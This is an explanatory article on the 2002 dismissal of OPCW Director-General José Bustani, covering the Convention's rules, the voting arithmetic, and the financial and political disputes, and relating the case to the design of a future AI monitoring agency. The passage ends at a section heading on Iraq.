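# The 2002 removal of OPCW Director-General José Bustani and the independence of treaty agency heads

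## The chemical weapons agency and the office of its Director-General

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is the agency in The Hague that checks whether states comply with the treaty banning chemical weapons. Its first Director-General was José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat. On 22 April 2002 the organisation's members, at the insistence of the United States, ended his appointment with immediate effect, three years early. In July 2003 the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes in international organisations, held the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages. Its ruling, *Judgment No. 2232*, also contains a neutral account of the main facts.

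The case matters to anyone designing a treaty agency because the states subject to inspection also appoint the chief inspector and fund the agency. The drafters of the chemical weapons treaty specified how to choose the Director-General and whose orders he must refuse, but not whether the members could remove him. Proposals for an international AI monitoring agency, which would verify whether states and companies keep to agreed limits on AI development, often use the OPCW or its nuclear counterpart, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), as a model.

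### What the Convention bans and what the OPCW inspects

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force on 29 April 1997. Its States Parties, the states bound by it, may never develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, use or transfer chemical weapons. They must destroy any they hold or have abandoned on another State Party's territory, and destroy or convert the factories that made them. As of September 2025, only four states had not joined: Israel, which had signed but not ratified the Convention, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan, which had not signed it.

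Much of the OPCW's inspection work has consisted of watching states destroy the weapons they declared, and inspectors had made 3,518 such visits by August 2025. States have now destroyed all 72,304 declared tons, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference. The United States finished last, in July 2023, so in 2002 OPCW inspectors were still monitoring the stockpiles of one of the agency's major funders.

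Civilian chemical plants are the other main group of inspected sites, and inspectors visited them 4,891 times in more than 80 countries over the same period. Many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses, so the Convention sorts the dangerous ones into three lists, or schedules. Schedule 1 covers toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful use, while Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals that have legitimate industrial uses but could also go into weapons. The Convention also covers plants that handle no scheduled chemicals but may still be able to make weapons-related material.

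The OPCW also has two procedures for suspected violations. Any State Party can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, which goes ahead unless three quarters of the governing board vote to stop it. No State Party has ever requested one. The OPCW can also investigate the alleged use of chemical weapons. In Syria, which joined in 2013, its investigators concluded in some cases that the country's own armed forces were responsible. An agency that may have to accuse its own members will antagonize some of them even if it does its job well.

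### The three organs

The Conference of the States Parties (the Conference) is the plenary organ, in which every member has one vote. It adopts the budget, elects the governing board, appoints the Director-General and oversees the other organs. Members first try to reach consensus on matters of substance. If they still have not done so after a 24-hour pause, a two-thirds majority of those "present and voting" decides. Abstentions are not counted, so ten votes to five would carry a motion even if every other member present abstained.

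The Executive Council, the governing board, supervises the staff and prepares the Conference's business. The Conference elects the Council's 41 members by region for two-year terms. Sixteen of the seats go, as a rule, to the states with the most significant chemical industries in their regions, so countries with a lot of industry to inspect reliably have seats on the body that recommends the Director-General. Unlike the Conference, the Council needs two thirds of all its members, or 28 yes votes, for a decision of substance, so an abstention has the same effect as a no.

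The Director-General heads the Technical Secretariat, which is the agency's staff, including its inspectors. The Secretariat carries out verification and drafts the budget. It must also inform the Council of any doubt about a state's compliance that it has been unable to resolve with that state.

### The rules on the Director-General

Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out the rules on the office, mostly in paragraphs 41 to 49. Under paragraph 43, the Conference appoints the Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, on the recommendation of the Executive Council. A Director-General can therefore serve at most eight years and, once in a second term, cannot be reappointed.

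Under paragraph 46, the Director-General, the inspectors and the other staff "shall not seek or receive instructions from any Government" or from any other source outside the organisation, such as a chemical company. People who work under such a rule are international civil servants, and they may not take orders from any government, including their own.

Under paragraph 47, each State Party must in turn respect the "exclusively international character" of the staff's responsibilities and must not try to influence them in their work. Article VIII sets no specific penalty for a breach. The Conference has a general power to remedy situations that contravene the Convention, but a majority would have to be willing to use it against a fellow member.

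Paragraph 49 gives the Director-General and the staff the privileges and immunities they need for "the independent exercise of their functions". Typically, this means a national court cannot try an official over official acts. The paragraph is weaker support for the office's independence than it looks, because the same words also cover government delegates to the OPCW, who routinely take instructions from their governments.

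None of these paragraphs provides for removal. The OPCW's Legal Adviser pointed this out to the Executive Council in March 2002, and Bustani circulated the opinion the day before the vote on his dismissal, in *Forwarding the Legal Adviser's Opinion Presented for Information to the Director-General* (OPCW, 2002). The Director-General could resign under his letter of appointment, but the Legal Adviser found nothing in the Convention that provided for the members ending a term early. The drafters had considered forced departures in at least one other context, since paragraph 2 forbids the organisation to deprive a state of its membership, but they wrote nothing either way about the Director-General. One could infer that whoever appoints may also dismiss, or that the four-year term cannot be cut short, and in 2002 the two sides drew these opposite conclusions.

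### What independence means

An agency head is the chief officer of an international organisation's staff, whatever the title. The head's independence consists of freedom from instructions and from reprisal: no government may tell the head how to decide matters within the head's authority, and none can punish the head for those decisions afterwards, by dismissal or other means. Article VIII covers instructions fairly thoroughly. Its protection against reprisal is weaker and rests mainly on the fixed term, the immunities and the members' promise not to exert influence.

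The Director-General is independent in this sense but still answers to the Conference and the Executive Council. Paragraph 44 makes him responsible to them for appointing the staff and running the Secretariat, and paragraph 46 describes the staff as officers "responsible only to the Conference and the Executive Council". The Conference can issue guidelines to him and cut his budget. If it votes for fewer inspections next year, he must comply, and doing so does not compromise his independence, but he must refuse if a single government asks him to skip a particular factory.

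Bustani himself accepted this distinction, telling foreign ministers in April 2002 that he could not resign at the demand of one member or a few but would comply with the wishes of all the members if they expressed them through a proper and transparent process. His letters are in the file he put before the Conference, the OPCW's *Information Relevant to Item 3 of the Provisional Agenda* (2002).

Supervision is harder to distinguish from political pressure in practice, because the Conference and the Executive Council consist of governments. A Conference vote can be ordinary supervision or one government's reprisal backed by enough others, and the vote count may be the same in both cases.

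### Which plant to visit

The Technical Secretariat's routine choice of which chemical plants to inspect shows what is at stake for a verifier. Under Part IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, a state must declare any site that makes more than 200 tonnes a year of organic chemicals that are not on the Convention's schedules. The Secretariat then picks sites at random, with the selection weighted by geography, what it knows about each plant and, in principle, proposals from States Parties. The state gets at least 120 hours' notice. The inspection lasts no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it, and its particular aim is to check that no Schedule 1 chemicals are present.

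A country's yearly total of visits, which also includes those to plants that make Schedule 3 chemicals, may not exceed three plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, or 20 if that is lower. A country with 100 declared sites can receive at most eight visits a year, so the choice of sites matters a good deal.

Because the States Parties had not agreed on a definitive method, the Director-General set the weights on an interim basis, as described in the OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology for the Selection* (2011). The staff give each plant a relevance score based on factors such as its products, its output and the time since its last inspection. Making chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine raises the score sharply. The staff then split each country's uninspected plants into thirds by score. After setting aside some visits for repeat inspections, they draw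 85 per cent of the remainder from the top third, 10 per cent from the middle and 5 per cent from the bottom. The Director-General reviews these percentages every year. Proposals from States Parties play no part. The same three pools were in use for the 2022 inspections (OPCW, 2023).

A country's chance of coming up in any one draw is the average of two shares. For the first, each country receives points equal to

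$$1 + \frac{\sqrt{n}}{2}$$

where *n* is the number of its plants in the pool, and its share is its points divided by everyone's points. A country with 400 plants has 11 points and a country with four has 2, so large industries attract more visits, but far from proportionally more. The second share works the same way, with the sum of the plants' relevance scores in place of *n*.

A government that wanted to keep inspectors away from one of its plants could press the Director-General to draw less from the top third, or ask him roughly when the next visit is likely. Article VIII forbids him to take such instructions. But if that government can also have him dismissed, it may never need to give any, because he can work out for himself which visits would be unwelcome. The other members rely on those inspections to know whether their neighbour is keeping the treaty, and they could not easily tell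 that the draw had changed.

Bustani had already had a dispute of this kind. By his own account, he once objected to a document that would have taken inspection planning away from the Secretariat, and its drafters changed it. He then told the Executive Council that choosing which facilities to inspect was the Secretariat's responsibility, and that too much regulation by the members would let them "influence, and even predict, the periods when inspections might occur". He wrote that no delegation objected.

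### The tribunal, the budget and the first Director-General

An administrative tribunal is a court that hears employment disputes between international organisations and their staff. Such tribunals exist because national courts generally cannot hear cases against international organisations. The ILO's tribunal, in Geneva, also takes cases from other organisations that accept its jurisdiction. The OPCW accepted it in a letter from its Director-General dated 2 July 1997, seven weeks after Bustani took office. By his count, 14 cases had gone to the tribunal by April 2002, and the OPCW had lost six of the ten decided. Until the tribunal ruled on Bustani's own complaint, it was unclear whether the Director-General could bring a case there as his staff could.

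An assessed contribution is the share of an organisation's budget that a member has a legal duty to pay. The OPCW calculates the shares from the United Nations scale, adjusted for differences in membership, and in 2002 the United States' share was 22 per cent. The duty is hard to enforce, because a member faces no penalty in the Conference until its arrears reach the amount due for the previous two full years, when it loses its vote. Late payment still disrupts the OPCW's work. In November 2026 Director-General Sabrina Dallafior-Matter told the Conference that about €20 million, a quarter of the year's budget, had not arrived, and that she had asked every division of the Secretariat to pause operational activities from 1 December, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026).

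Bustani, born in 1945, came to the OPCW from the Brazilian foreign service. The Conference appointed him on 13 May 1997, two weeks after the Convention entered into force, and membership grew from 87 states to 145 while he was in charge. On 19 May 2000, a year before his first term ended, the Conference renewed his appointment by acclamation, with no member openly opposed. His second term began on 13 May 2001 and was due to end on 12 May 2005.

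Bustani and the OPCW later disagreed about what the renewal showed of the members' opinion of him. Bustani wrote to the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, that it had come early at the specific initiative of the United States. The OPCW argued before the Administrative Tribunal that some members already had reservations about his management style and had accepted him again only because there was no other candidate. The judges remarked that these reservations had not prevented a unanimous vote. Bustani replied that a year would have been enough time to find someone else, since the members found his replacement in two months after his dismissal.

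## How Bustani was removed, January to July 2002

### The approach to Brazil and the demand to resign

In January 2002, 20 months after the members had renewed Bustani's appointment, US diplomats asked the government of Brazil to recall him. By Bustani's account, Brazil replied that the request was inappropriate, that it was fully satisfied with his work and that it had no say in his future. Brazil was right on the last point, because he worked for the OPCW and could not take instructions from the Brazilian government. According to a US official cited in *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002), Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea joined the effort to have Brazil withdraw him. The United States gave mismanagement as its complaint, but many of Bustani's defenders suspected that his attempts to bring Iraq into the Convention were a bigger reason.

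The main source for the next few weeks is Bustani's letters, which he circulated to all members through the OPCW in April. They give only his side, though British and US officials have confirmed several of the steps. On 18 February the US Alternate Permanent Representative, deputy to an ambassador based in Washington, met separately with two officers of Bustani's private office. The Representative told each of them that Bustani had to leave within 30 days to avoid damage to his reputation, and that the Executive Council's March session would probably suffer if he did not. That deadline fell on 20 March, the second day of the session.

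Three days later Bustani wrote to Powell. He said he had learned of the charges only from his own staff and other governments, and he offered to travel to Washington at any time. He asked for an early answer so that Council members could get instructions from their capitals if the matter was going to come before them.

On 28 February, US officials first asked Bustani directly to resign. He refused and proposed talks, which by his account the United States turned down. On 1 March the US representative told him that the United States was taking its case to the governments of all the Council's members. On 11 March Bustani wrote to those governments' foreign ministers, asking who would do the same next time, and for what reason, if one member could dictate his departure now.

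Britain's ambassador, Colin Budd, told Bustani on 15 March that he ought to resign, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2002), the record of the British Parliament. Ministers later explained that a significant number of Council members had said they had lost confidence in Bustani. Budd spoke to him a week before the Council voted, so the British government must have relied on what other governments had told it privately.

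John Bolton, the under secretary of state whose bureau handled arms control, was the most senior American to confront Bustani in person. According to an Associated Press investigation that the Sun Journal published in 2005, Bolton met Bustani in The Hague on the eve of the Council's meeting and asked him to resign. Bustani refused. Bob Rigg, a former aide to Bustani, recalled that Bolton then left, saying something like "Now we'll do it the other way". Avis Bohlen, a former deputy of Bolton's, told the AP that removing Bustani had not been Bolton's idea, but that he took it up enthusiastically and was "very much in charge of the whole campaign".

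### The Council rejects the motion

The Council met from 19 to 22 March. The US delegation asked Bustani to resign and proposed a no-confidence motion, which did not require proof of any fault. The motion could not have removed him even if it had passed, but it would have made his position much harder to defend.

The Council voted on three proposals, and each fell short of the required two-thirds majority, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Executive Council on the Performance of Its Activities* (2002). Brazil first argued that the Council had no competence to consider the US motion. The Council then voted on the US motion itself. Finally, Brazil proposed that a committee of the Council's chairman and vice-chairmen, Bustani and any interested members review Bustani's activities and recommend ways to improve dialogue. The Council therefore ended its session without taking a position on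 Bustani.

Baroness Symons, a British minister, gave the House of Lords the figures for the no-confidence vote, which she dated to 22 March. Hansard's *Chemical Weapons* (2002) records that 17 members voted for the motion, five voted against and 18 abstained. The forty-first member was absent. The motion needed 28 votes, so it fell 11 short. Bustani told governments that 24 members had voted no or abstained, but he must have included the absent member in that count.

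Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002), a news review, wrongly described the motion as "carried" after the vote of 17 to 5. The motion would have passed under the Conference's rules, which ignore abstentions, since 17 is 77 per cent of the 22 votes cast. An Agence France-Presse report in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, gave the correct result on the day of the vote.

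Although the vote failed, US State Department spokesman Philip Reeker said on 22 March that it proved Bustani could no longer lead effectively and should therefore resign. The British government made a similar argument the following month, saying it had voted for dismissal because he had lost the confidence of a significant number of Council members.

### The route around the Council

The United States submitted its request for a special session of the Conference also on 22 March. Bustani noted that the Council had no consensus for one, but the Council's agreement was unnecessary if one third of the 145 member states, or 49 including the United States, supported the request. The Council met again on 28 March and drew up the session's agenda.

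Washington got enough governments to agree to a meeting, which committed them to much less than a vote to dismiss Bustani would. The OPCW (2002) announced that one third of the members had concurred and that the session would open on Sunday 21 April. That was the last day possible under the Conference's rules, which required the session to take place within 30 days of the request.

On 2 April, while governments were still deciding whether to support the request, Bustani wrote to the foreign ministers of the members that did not sit on the Council. He complained that the United States had not supplied the explanatory memoranda that should accompany new agenda items, so governments had to decide on a meeting without knowing the reasons for it. He ended the letter with what he called a seemingly "mundane matter of procedure". Abstentions had helped him in the Council, but in the Conference they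 would not count as votes, so the motion would need fewer votes to pass and governments that wanted him to stay would have to vote no.

The warning was correct, but a week later Bustani's own special assistant, Gordon Vachon, contradicted it by saying that dismissal would require the support of two thirds of the entire membership. That would have been 97 states, and Vachon doubted that the Americans could get them. Press reports also disagreed about the threshold, according to Disarmament Diplomacy. A government that relied on the press rather than the warning it had been sent could easily have believed that abstaining was a safe way to protect Bustani.

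### The US draft decision

The Conference's members received the text they would vote on, the OPCW's *Draft Decision Under Item Three of the Provisional Agenda* (2002), only on 19 April, two days before the session. Twenty-five states sponsored it. Most were European, including Germany, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom, and the others were the United States, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Uzbekistan. More states had joined as sponsors by the day of the vote.

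The draft is very short. Its preamble states that the OPCW and the Convention are "in jeopardy" because of a "lack of confidence in the present Director-General". It also recalls paragraph 19 of Article VIII, under which the Conference may consider and decide any matter within the scope of the Convention. The operative part would end Bustani's appointment "effective immediately" and start the search for a successor "who can enjoy the full confidence of all the States Parties".

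The draft decision does not allege that Bustani broke any rule, and it mentions none of the some thirty complaints in a paper the United States had circulated in early March. In substance, it repeats the no-confidence motion and adds his dismissal. The sponsors cited only paragraph 19 as a legal basis, and the members disagreed over whether that was enough.

A text of this kind was easier to support than a list of charges would have been. Governments that thought some of the American complaints were unfounded could still vote for it, because they had to accept only that confidence had gone, which the sponsors' own votes would show. The text also gave Bustani very little to answer.

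### The special session

The session opened at 17:20 on 21 April. Heinrich Reimann, the Swiss ambassador, chaired it, and 113 of the 145 members took part. According to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), Bustani told the delegates he had refused to resign so that every member, "and not only the most powerful", would have the right to remove him. He added that if he had agreed to go quietly, his opponents would have allowed him a dignified exit and praised his record.

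The head of the US delegation, Donald Mahley, replied that the leadership's failings were well known and that the Council had discussed management problems at almost every meeting. He said he did not intend to go into particular instances. Some delegations reportedly booed him for the lack of detail.

Bustani had also raised a point under the financial regulations, and the chairman asked the ambassadors of Algeria, France and Sri Lanka to calculate the cost of the dismissal. Their figure was €217,335.12, which the Conference accepted.

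Brazil still would not agree to the dismissal after the 24-hour pause, so on 22 April the members voted by roll call. The OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002) records 48 votes in favour, seven against and 43 abstentions, with a full list of names. The motion needed two thirds of the 55 votes cast, or 37, so it passed, and Bustani was out of office at once.

The 48 votes in favour were 87 per cent of the votes cast, excluding abstentions, and 33 per cent of the membership. Slightly less than half of the 98 states that answered the roll call voted in favour, and the other 50 voted no or abstained.

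### The counting rule and the abstentions

The United States changed hardly any minds among the Council's members between March and April. All 41 members also belonged to the Conference, so one can compare their votes in the two months.

| | Council, 22 March | The same 41 states in the Conference, 22 April | All members in the Conference, 22 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 17 | 18 | 48 |
| Against | 5 | 6 | 7 |
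| Abstained | 18 | 16 | 43 |
| Did not vote | 1 | 1 | 47 |
| Share of votes cast | 77% | 75% | 87% |
| Share of members | 41% | 44% | 33% |

Among these 41 states, the motion gained one vote and the opposition gained Mexico, which had not been one of the five noes in March. Eighteen votes would have failed in the Council, just as 17 had. A smaller share of all members supported the motion in the Conference, where it passed, than in the Council, where it failed. Moving the question to the Conference gave the United States a different counting rule, and this mattered more than any persuasion of Council members in the intervening month.

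How close was Bustani to surviving? If the 48 supporters had all voted as they did, the motion would have passed with *N* votes against it as long as

$$\frac{48}{48+N} \geq \frac{2}{3}$$

which is true up to *N* = 24. Twenty-five votes against would have defeated it. There were seven, so 18 of the 43 abstainers could have kept him in office by voting no. Alternatively, 12 of the supporters could have done it by changing sides, since a vote that moves from yes to no counts twice, but there is no sign that so many were wavering.

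The abstainers were 18 Asian states, 13 African ones, nine from Latin America, and France, Monaco and the Holy See. The Asian abstainers alone could have blocked the dismissal by voting no. France was the only one of the European Union's 15 members that did not vote for it. No Latin American state voted for it. Brazil, Cuba and Mexico voted no, as did Belarus, China, Iran and Russia, while Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Panama, Peru, Uruguay and Venezuela abstained.

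Of the 104 members without a Council seat, 30 voted for the dismissal, 27 abstained and only Belarus voted against. Bustani had explained what an abstention would do in his letter of 2 April to these governments, including all 27 that abstained. Council members such as France and Argentina could read the same letter in the file he circulated before the session.

This doesn't mean that 18 governments wanted him to stay. Some probably thought he had become a liability, or did not much care. Abstaining also let a government avoid endorsing the dismissal without openly opposing the United States. An OPCW official told Brugger that the United States had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if he remained. But the abstainers cannot easily claim that the procedure took them by surprise, and whatever they intended, their abstentions let the 48 governments that voted to dismiss him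 decide the outcome.

Two published accounts of the April vote contain errors. Disarmament Diplomacy reported six votes against, leaving out Belarus. The Associated Press reported in its investigation that 15 of the states present had no voting rights because of unpaid dues. That number is the difference between the 113 participants and the 98 that answered the roll call. But the OPCW lists two of those 15, Gabon and Ukraine, as absent. Unpaid dues explain why 12 of the other 13 did not vote. The thirteenth, Cameroon, was not on the list of debtors. Its formal credentials had not arrived, which may be why it did not vote.

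### Did the United States pay for votes?

On the day of the vote, Brazilian newspapers alleged that the United States had agreed to pay some members' overdue contributions in return for their support. Payment before the vote could have restored a debtor's right to take part in it. A State Department official, speaking anonymously the next day, said there was "absolutely nothing" to the stories and that Washington had given no one money to pay arrears. Disarmament Diplomacy, which reported both the claim and the denial, added that a number of states had reportedly paid in the days or even hours before the vote, but did not say which states or where the money came from.

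The OPCW's list of debtors gives the allegation little support. The OPCW's *States Parties in Arrears in the Payment of Their Financial Contributions* (2002) shows that 30 members had no vote on 22 April. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, gives 31 for the end of April 2001, and there were 28 in September 2002. A wave of payments that brought in new voters would probably have caused a visible dip in April 2002, but the figures show none. A few payments could still be hidden in these totals, because other states may have fallen into arrears at about the same time.

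The sums on the list are also hard to reconcile with an organised US effort to buy votes by paying other countries' dues. Nicaragua, which had sent a delegation, could have recovered its vote for €88. Moldova, one of the 25 sponsors of the US draft, could not vote for it because it had not paid €94,285. Restoring the votes of all 12 debtors in the hall would have cost €355,371, and restoring those of the nine with the smaller debts would have cost about €75,000.

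Extra votes would not have changed the result, because with seven states against, the motion needed only 14 votes in favour and received 48. The allegation remains unproven on the available evidence, and it matters mainly for what it would imply about American conduct.

### The search for a successor

The Conference had dismissed Bustani without a candidate to replace him. On 24 April it decided to meet again by 10 June to appoint a new Director-General, and the Deputy Director-General, John Gee of Australia, ran the Technical Secretariat in the meantime.

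Observers expected another Latin American to succeed Bustani, but at the end of May the Latin American and Caribbean group announced that it would not present a candidate (Tregonning 2002, *CWC Report*). When the Council met on 31 May, there were no candidates. It appealed to all members, and to developing countries in particular, to propose someone by 24 June, and the Conference's deadline of 10 June passed.

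Argentina, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Slovakia nominated candidates. After Argentina put forward Rogelio Pfirter, the other three withdrew theirs, which allowed the Council to recommend him by consensus on 16 July. The Conference appointed him by acclamation on 25 July, 94 days after it had dismissed Bustani. Argentina had abstained in the April vote on Bustani's dismissal.

Pfirter received a full four-year term, to 24 July 2006, rather than the remainder of Bustani's, which would have ended in May 2005. Bustani had filed a complaint with the ILO's Administrative Tribunal on 19 July, three days after the Council's recommendation, challenging the members' right to dismiss him. The complaint was already pending when they appointed his successor.

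## Mismanagement or Iraq: the reasons given and the reasons suspected

The decision to dismiss Bustani cited only a loss of confidence, so any more specific reasons must be drawn from what American officials said and circulated beforehand. On 20 March 2002, State Department spokesman Richard Boucher summarised the complaints as "financial mismanagement", a demoralised staff and "ill-considered initiatives". According to Disarmament Diplomacy, when a reporter asked whether the campaign had anything to do with Iraq, he replied only that it was about how the organisation operated.

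The State Department made the longer version of its case in a paper of some thirty complaints, which Brugger dates to 1 March and Disarmament Diplomacy to 6 March. In it the United States said that Bustani had "seriously undermined the functioning and authority of the Executive Council", had threatened some governments with punitive inspections, and had volunteered OPCW inspectors for work in Iraq despite members' objections. Iraq was therefore among Washington's stated reasons, but the two sides disagree about how much it counted and whether Bustani would have been removed over the other complaints alone.

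American officials presented Bustani's removal as a way to save the Convention. The State Department titled its fact sheet of 2 April "Preserving the Chemical Weapons Convention", according to *U.S. Initiative to Oust OPCW Director-General* (2002), a note in an American law journal. Mahley, the head of the US delegation, argued in his *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties* (2002) that a government wanting the Convention to fail could have left Bustani in charge.

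Bustani answered the charges in 61 numbered paragraphs, which he circulated through the OPCW before the special session. He declined to discuss anything from before May 2000 because the members had reappointed him then. That is a fair argument, but some of the OPCW's budget problems began in its first years.

### The money

On finances, Mahley argued that Bustani had overspent in 2000, failed to match spending to income, proposed budgets that members would never accept, and left the Council without reliable information during the 2001 crisis. He conceded that the difficulties were "not solely" of Bustani's making.

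Bustani replied that auditors appointed by the members had never reported mismanagement or impropriety. He added that since the preparatory body of 1993, the OPCW's chief financial and administrative officers had all been Americans nominated by the US government. In his speech to the OPCW's special session, he said that the auditor's report for 2001, due within days, would again find nothing wrong.

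Neither reply settles much. According to the OPCW's audit report for 2001, the auditor's task was to obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts contained no material misstatement, and to carry out a general review of financial procedures. The accounts could be honest even if the budget was unrealistic. The American administrators' role makes it harder for Washington to blame Bustani alone, but he was their superior. According to Hansard, a British minister told Parliament that Bustani had himself occasionally criticised his financial staff.

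The best outside evidence comes from *Chemical Weapons* (2002), by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The GAO found that the OPCW had overestimated its income every year since 1997, partly because of how it budgeted for visits to weapons sites. Countries with chemical weapons must reimburse the OPCW for inspecting the weapons' destruction, and the Secretariat predicted this income from the countries' own destruction plans. When a destruction plant ran late, the OPCW had fewer inspections to bill for.

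| Period | Reimbursements budgeted | Reimbursements invoiced | Share invoiced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–98 | $8.2 million | $5.9 million | 72% |
| 1999 | $6.6 million | $3.3 million | 51% |
| 2000 | $5.1 million | $3.3 million | 65% |
| 2001 | $3.6 million | $2.6 million | 72% |

The $1.8 million gap in 2000 equals nearly two thirds of that year's $2.8 million deficit, although the inspections that did not take place must also have saved some money. This fits Bustani's explanation that one member had fallen behind with its destruction programme. According to him, the Conference accepted this in May 2001, held neither him nor the Secretariat responsible, and covered the deficit with the 1999 surplus.

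But a similar gap had already appeared in earlier budgets. The OPCW's external auditor and its financial advisory body had been asking for more realistic budgets since 1998. In 2001 the advisory body said that the Secretariat had known about the shortfall in 2000 and should have managed the budget more carefully. The GAO also found that the Secretariat sent invoices late and sometimes got them wrong, which gave governments a reason to withhold payment. These are fairly ordinary management faults, but they are real, so Bustani's claim that there was "no mismanagement" at the OPCW goes too far.

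Member states also contributed heavily to the financial problem. In June 2002 they owed more than $2 million for past inspections of weapons sites, of which the United States owed $1.4 million. Bustani wrote that in 2001 the OPCW could spend only €56 million of the €59.6 million due to it, because the rest had not arrived on time. Under the rules, the late money would go back to the members as a surplus. He also said that the European Union had commended his austerity measures that September.

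Bustani complained that one member had fixed the ceiling for the 2002 budget and told the others to "take it as a cold fact". The Conference approved €61.9 million on the assumption that the Secretariat would save €3 million by leaving the equivalent of 30 posts empty. According to Bustani, the Secretariat had estimated salaries correctly, and a few governments then insisted on changing the assumptions. The GAO confirmed that the budget understated the rise in staff costs by about $1.8 million, but did not say who was responsible.

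Inspections fell sharply as a result. The OPCW carried out 200 of the 293 it had planned for 2001, and only 75 of the 132 planned for the chemical industry. Boucher cited a similar shortfall in 2002 as evidence against Bustani, who blamed it on underfunding. The United States had also complained about his requests for double-digit budget increases. Those requests look less extravagant given that, after his dismissal, the OPCW's Deputy Director-General told the GAO that the budget might have to grow by 50 per cent to support the inspections expected over the next few years.

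### The staff, the Council and the deputy

Bustani admitted that morale was "sometimes low". He attributed this to unstable finances, pressure from some members to cut jobs, the lack of a pension fund, and a limit on length of service that left no room for promotions. To show that staff were not rushing to leave, he said that turnover among fixed-term staff in 2001 was 8 per cent, against the 15 per cent assumed in the budget. Low turnover is weak evidence of good morale, since unhappy people often stay in a job.

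According to the US paper, employment cases that the OPCW lost at the ILO's tribunal had cost "millions of dollars". Bustani put the figure at $408,936. The most expensive case arose because he had dismissed an employee two months into his first term. He maintained that he had been right in substance, but the OPCW lost because he had not followed the correct procedure.

Mahley accused Bustani of "disdain" for the Council and of refusing to consult it. Bustani answered that no Director-General could stop the Council from taking decisions, and that disputes among its own members had paralysed it. At one recent session it had taken five decisions and deferred 27. The underlying disagreement was about what the job allowed. Mahley complained that Bustani claimed to have 145 bosses but in practice answered to none. Disarmament Diplomacy's *OPWC Searches For New Director-General after Bustani Dismissal*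 (2002) reports that, the day after the dismissal, Mahley said a Director-General should not "push the boundaries" or "free-lance on controversial issues", and that Washington had shared its views on the role with Bustani as early as 1998. If so, Bustani had more warning than he admitted. But the United States backed his renewal in 2000, and in May 2001 its representative publicly thanked him for his "tireless work".

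John Gee, the Australian deputy, mattered more to the Americans than the public argument suggested. A US official told Brugger that Bustani's attempt to remove Gee was "the straw that broke the camel's back". Mahley also raised it with the OPCW's American employees on 18 March, according to *Summary of Meeting Between Ambassador Don Mahley and U.S. Staff Members* (Mills, 2002), an informal account not meant for attribution. Mahley was angry that Bustani had transferred functions from Gee to a Russian official, whom he thought Bustani was building up as the only possible successor from inside the Secretariat. Washington would not have accepted a Russian Director-General. Bustani replied that Gee still chaired the committees on contracts, investments and contract renewals, and that no inspection plan was valid without Gee's signature.

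The only specific incident Mahley described in his speech to the special session also concerned Gee's post. He quoted from a document that he said the United States had received privately on 5 April. According to the document, Bustani was ready to give the deputy's post to an American "freely chosen by the United States" as part of a search for ways to make the special session unnecessary. Mahley said the United States had refused, and he invited delegates to compare the offer with Bustani's speeches about independence.

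The accusation is serious because a Director-General who traded a senior post to keep his own job would have been doing what he accused the Americans of demanding. Bustani took the floor to call it slanderous, as he recalled in another statement to the OPCW the next day. It is unclear who wrote the passage Mahley read out. It refers to Bustani in the third person, so an intermediary may have written it, with or without his approval.

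The British government added little. On 23 April Ben Bradshaw, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that there had been "serious management problems" but said he would rather not give details because he was unsure whether parliamentary privilege, which protects speakers from libel suits, covered him. Andrew Mackinlay, an MP from his own party, asked whether Bustani had "merely disobliged the Americans" or "had his hands in the till", and Bradshaw accused him of neither. A written answer in Hansard (2002) the next day gave the long-term viability of the Convention as the main concern.

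### Inspections of American plants

Bustani believed that his real offence was treating the United States like any other member. He told the special session that inspectors must have the same access in every country, and that governments could not choose which areas inspectors might see. He also said that, early in his first term, one member, which he did not name, had tried to make him hand over a copy of every inspection report. He was blunter with a Brazilian newspaper, saying, "The Americans aren't used to inspections in their companies."

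The US paper accused Bustani himself of misusing inspections, saying he had threatened punitive visits to industrial sites in five states that had formally protested to him about finance and verification. Bustani replied that he could not choose sites alone because every inspection plan needed four signatures, including those of his deputy and the directors of verification and inspection. He acknowledged a decision in March 2001 to carry out 25 industry inspections in the two months before the annual Conference. He said that he wanted to get more of the programme done, that his deputy agreed, and that the only change to the plan was to reduce the number of visits to the United States so that the American authorities could cope. The United States had many inspections that year because it had declared its chemical plants three years late.

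This explains the number of inspections but does not rule out a threat made in conversation. A rush of visits just before a meeting about money could also have felt like pressure to the governments concerned, whatever he intended.

After his dismissal, Bustani described a more direct confrontation. He wrote in a Brazilian academic journal in 2002 that Bolton had telephoned him "in a menacing tone" in June 2001 to interfere in decisions that were the Director-General's to make. In an interview with *Le Monde*, he said that Bolton had wanted him to overlook some results of US inspections and to hire certain Americans, and that he had refused. Bolton declined to comment for the Associated Press investigation in the Sun Journal.

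The only evidence for this call is Bustani's own account, which is hard to reconcile with what he wrote while in office. In February 2002 he told Powell that he could see no suggestion in his correspondence with US officials of "such a serious gulf" between them. In his reply to the charges he wrote that he had considered his relations with the major contributors "excellent". He may well have left a hostile phone call out of a conciliatory letter because he was trying to keep his job, and a call would not show up in correspondence anyway. But he could have used it in April, when he was arguing that Washington had violated his independence, and he did not mention it in his letters, his replies to the charges or his speech of 21 April.

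### The plan to bring in Iraq

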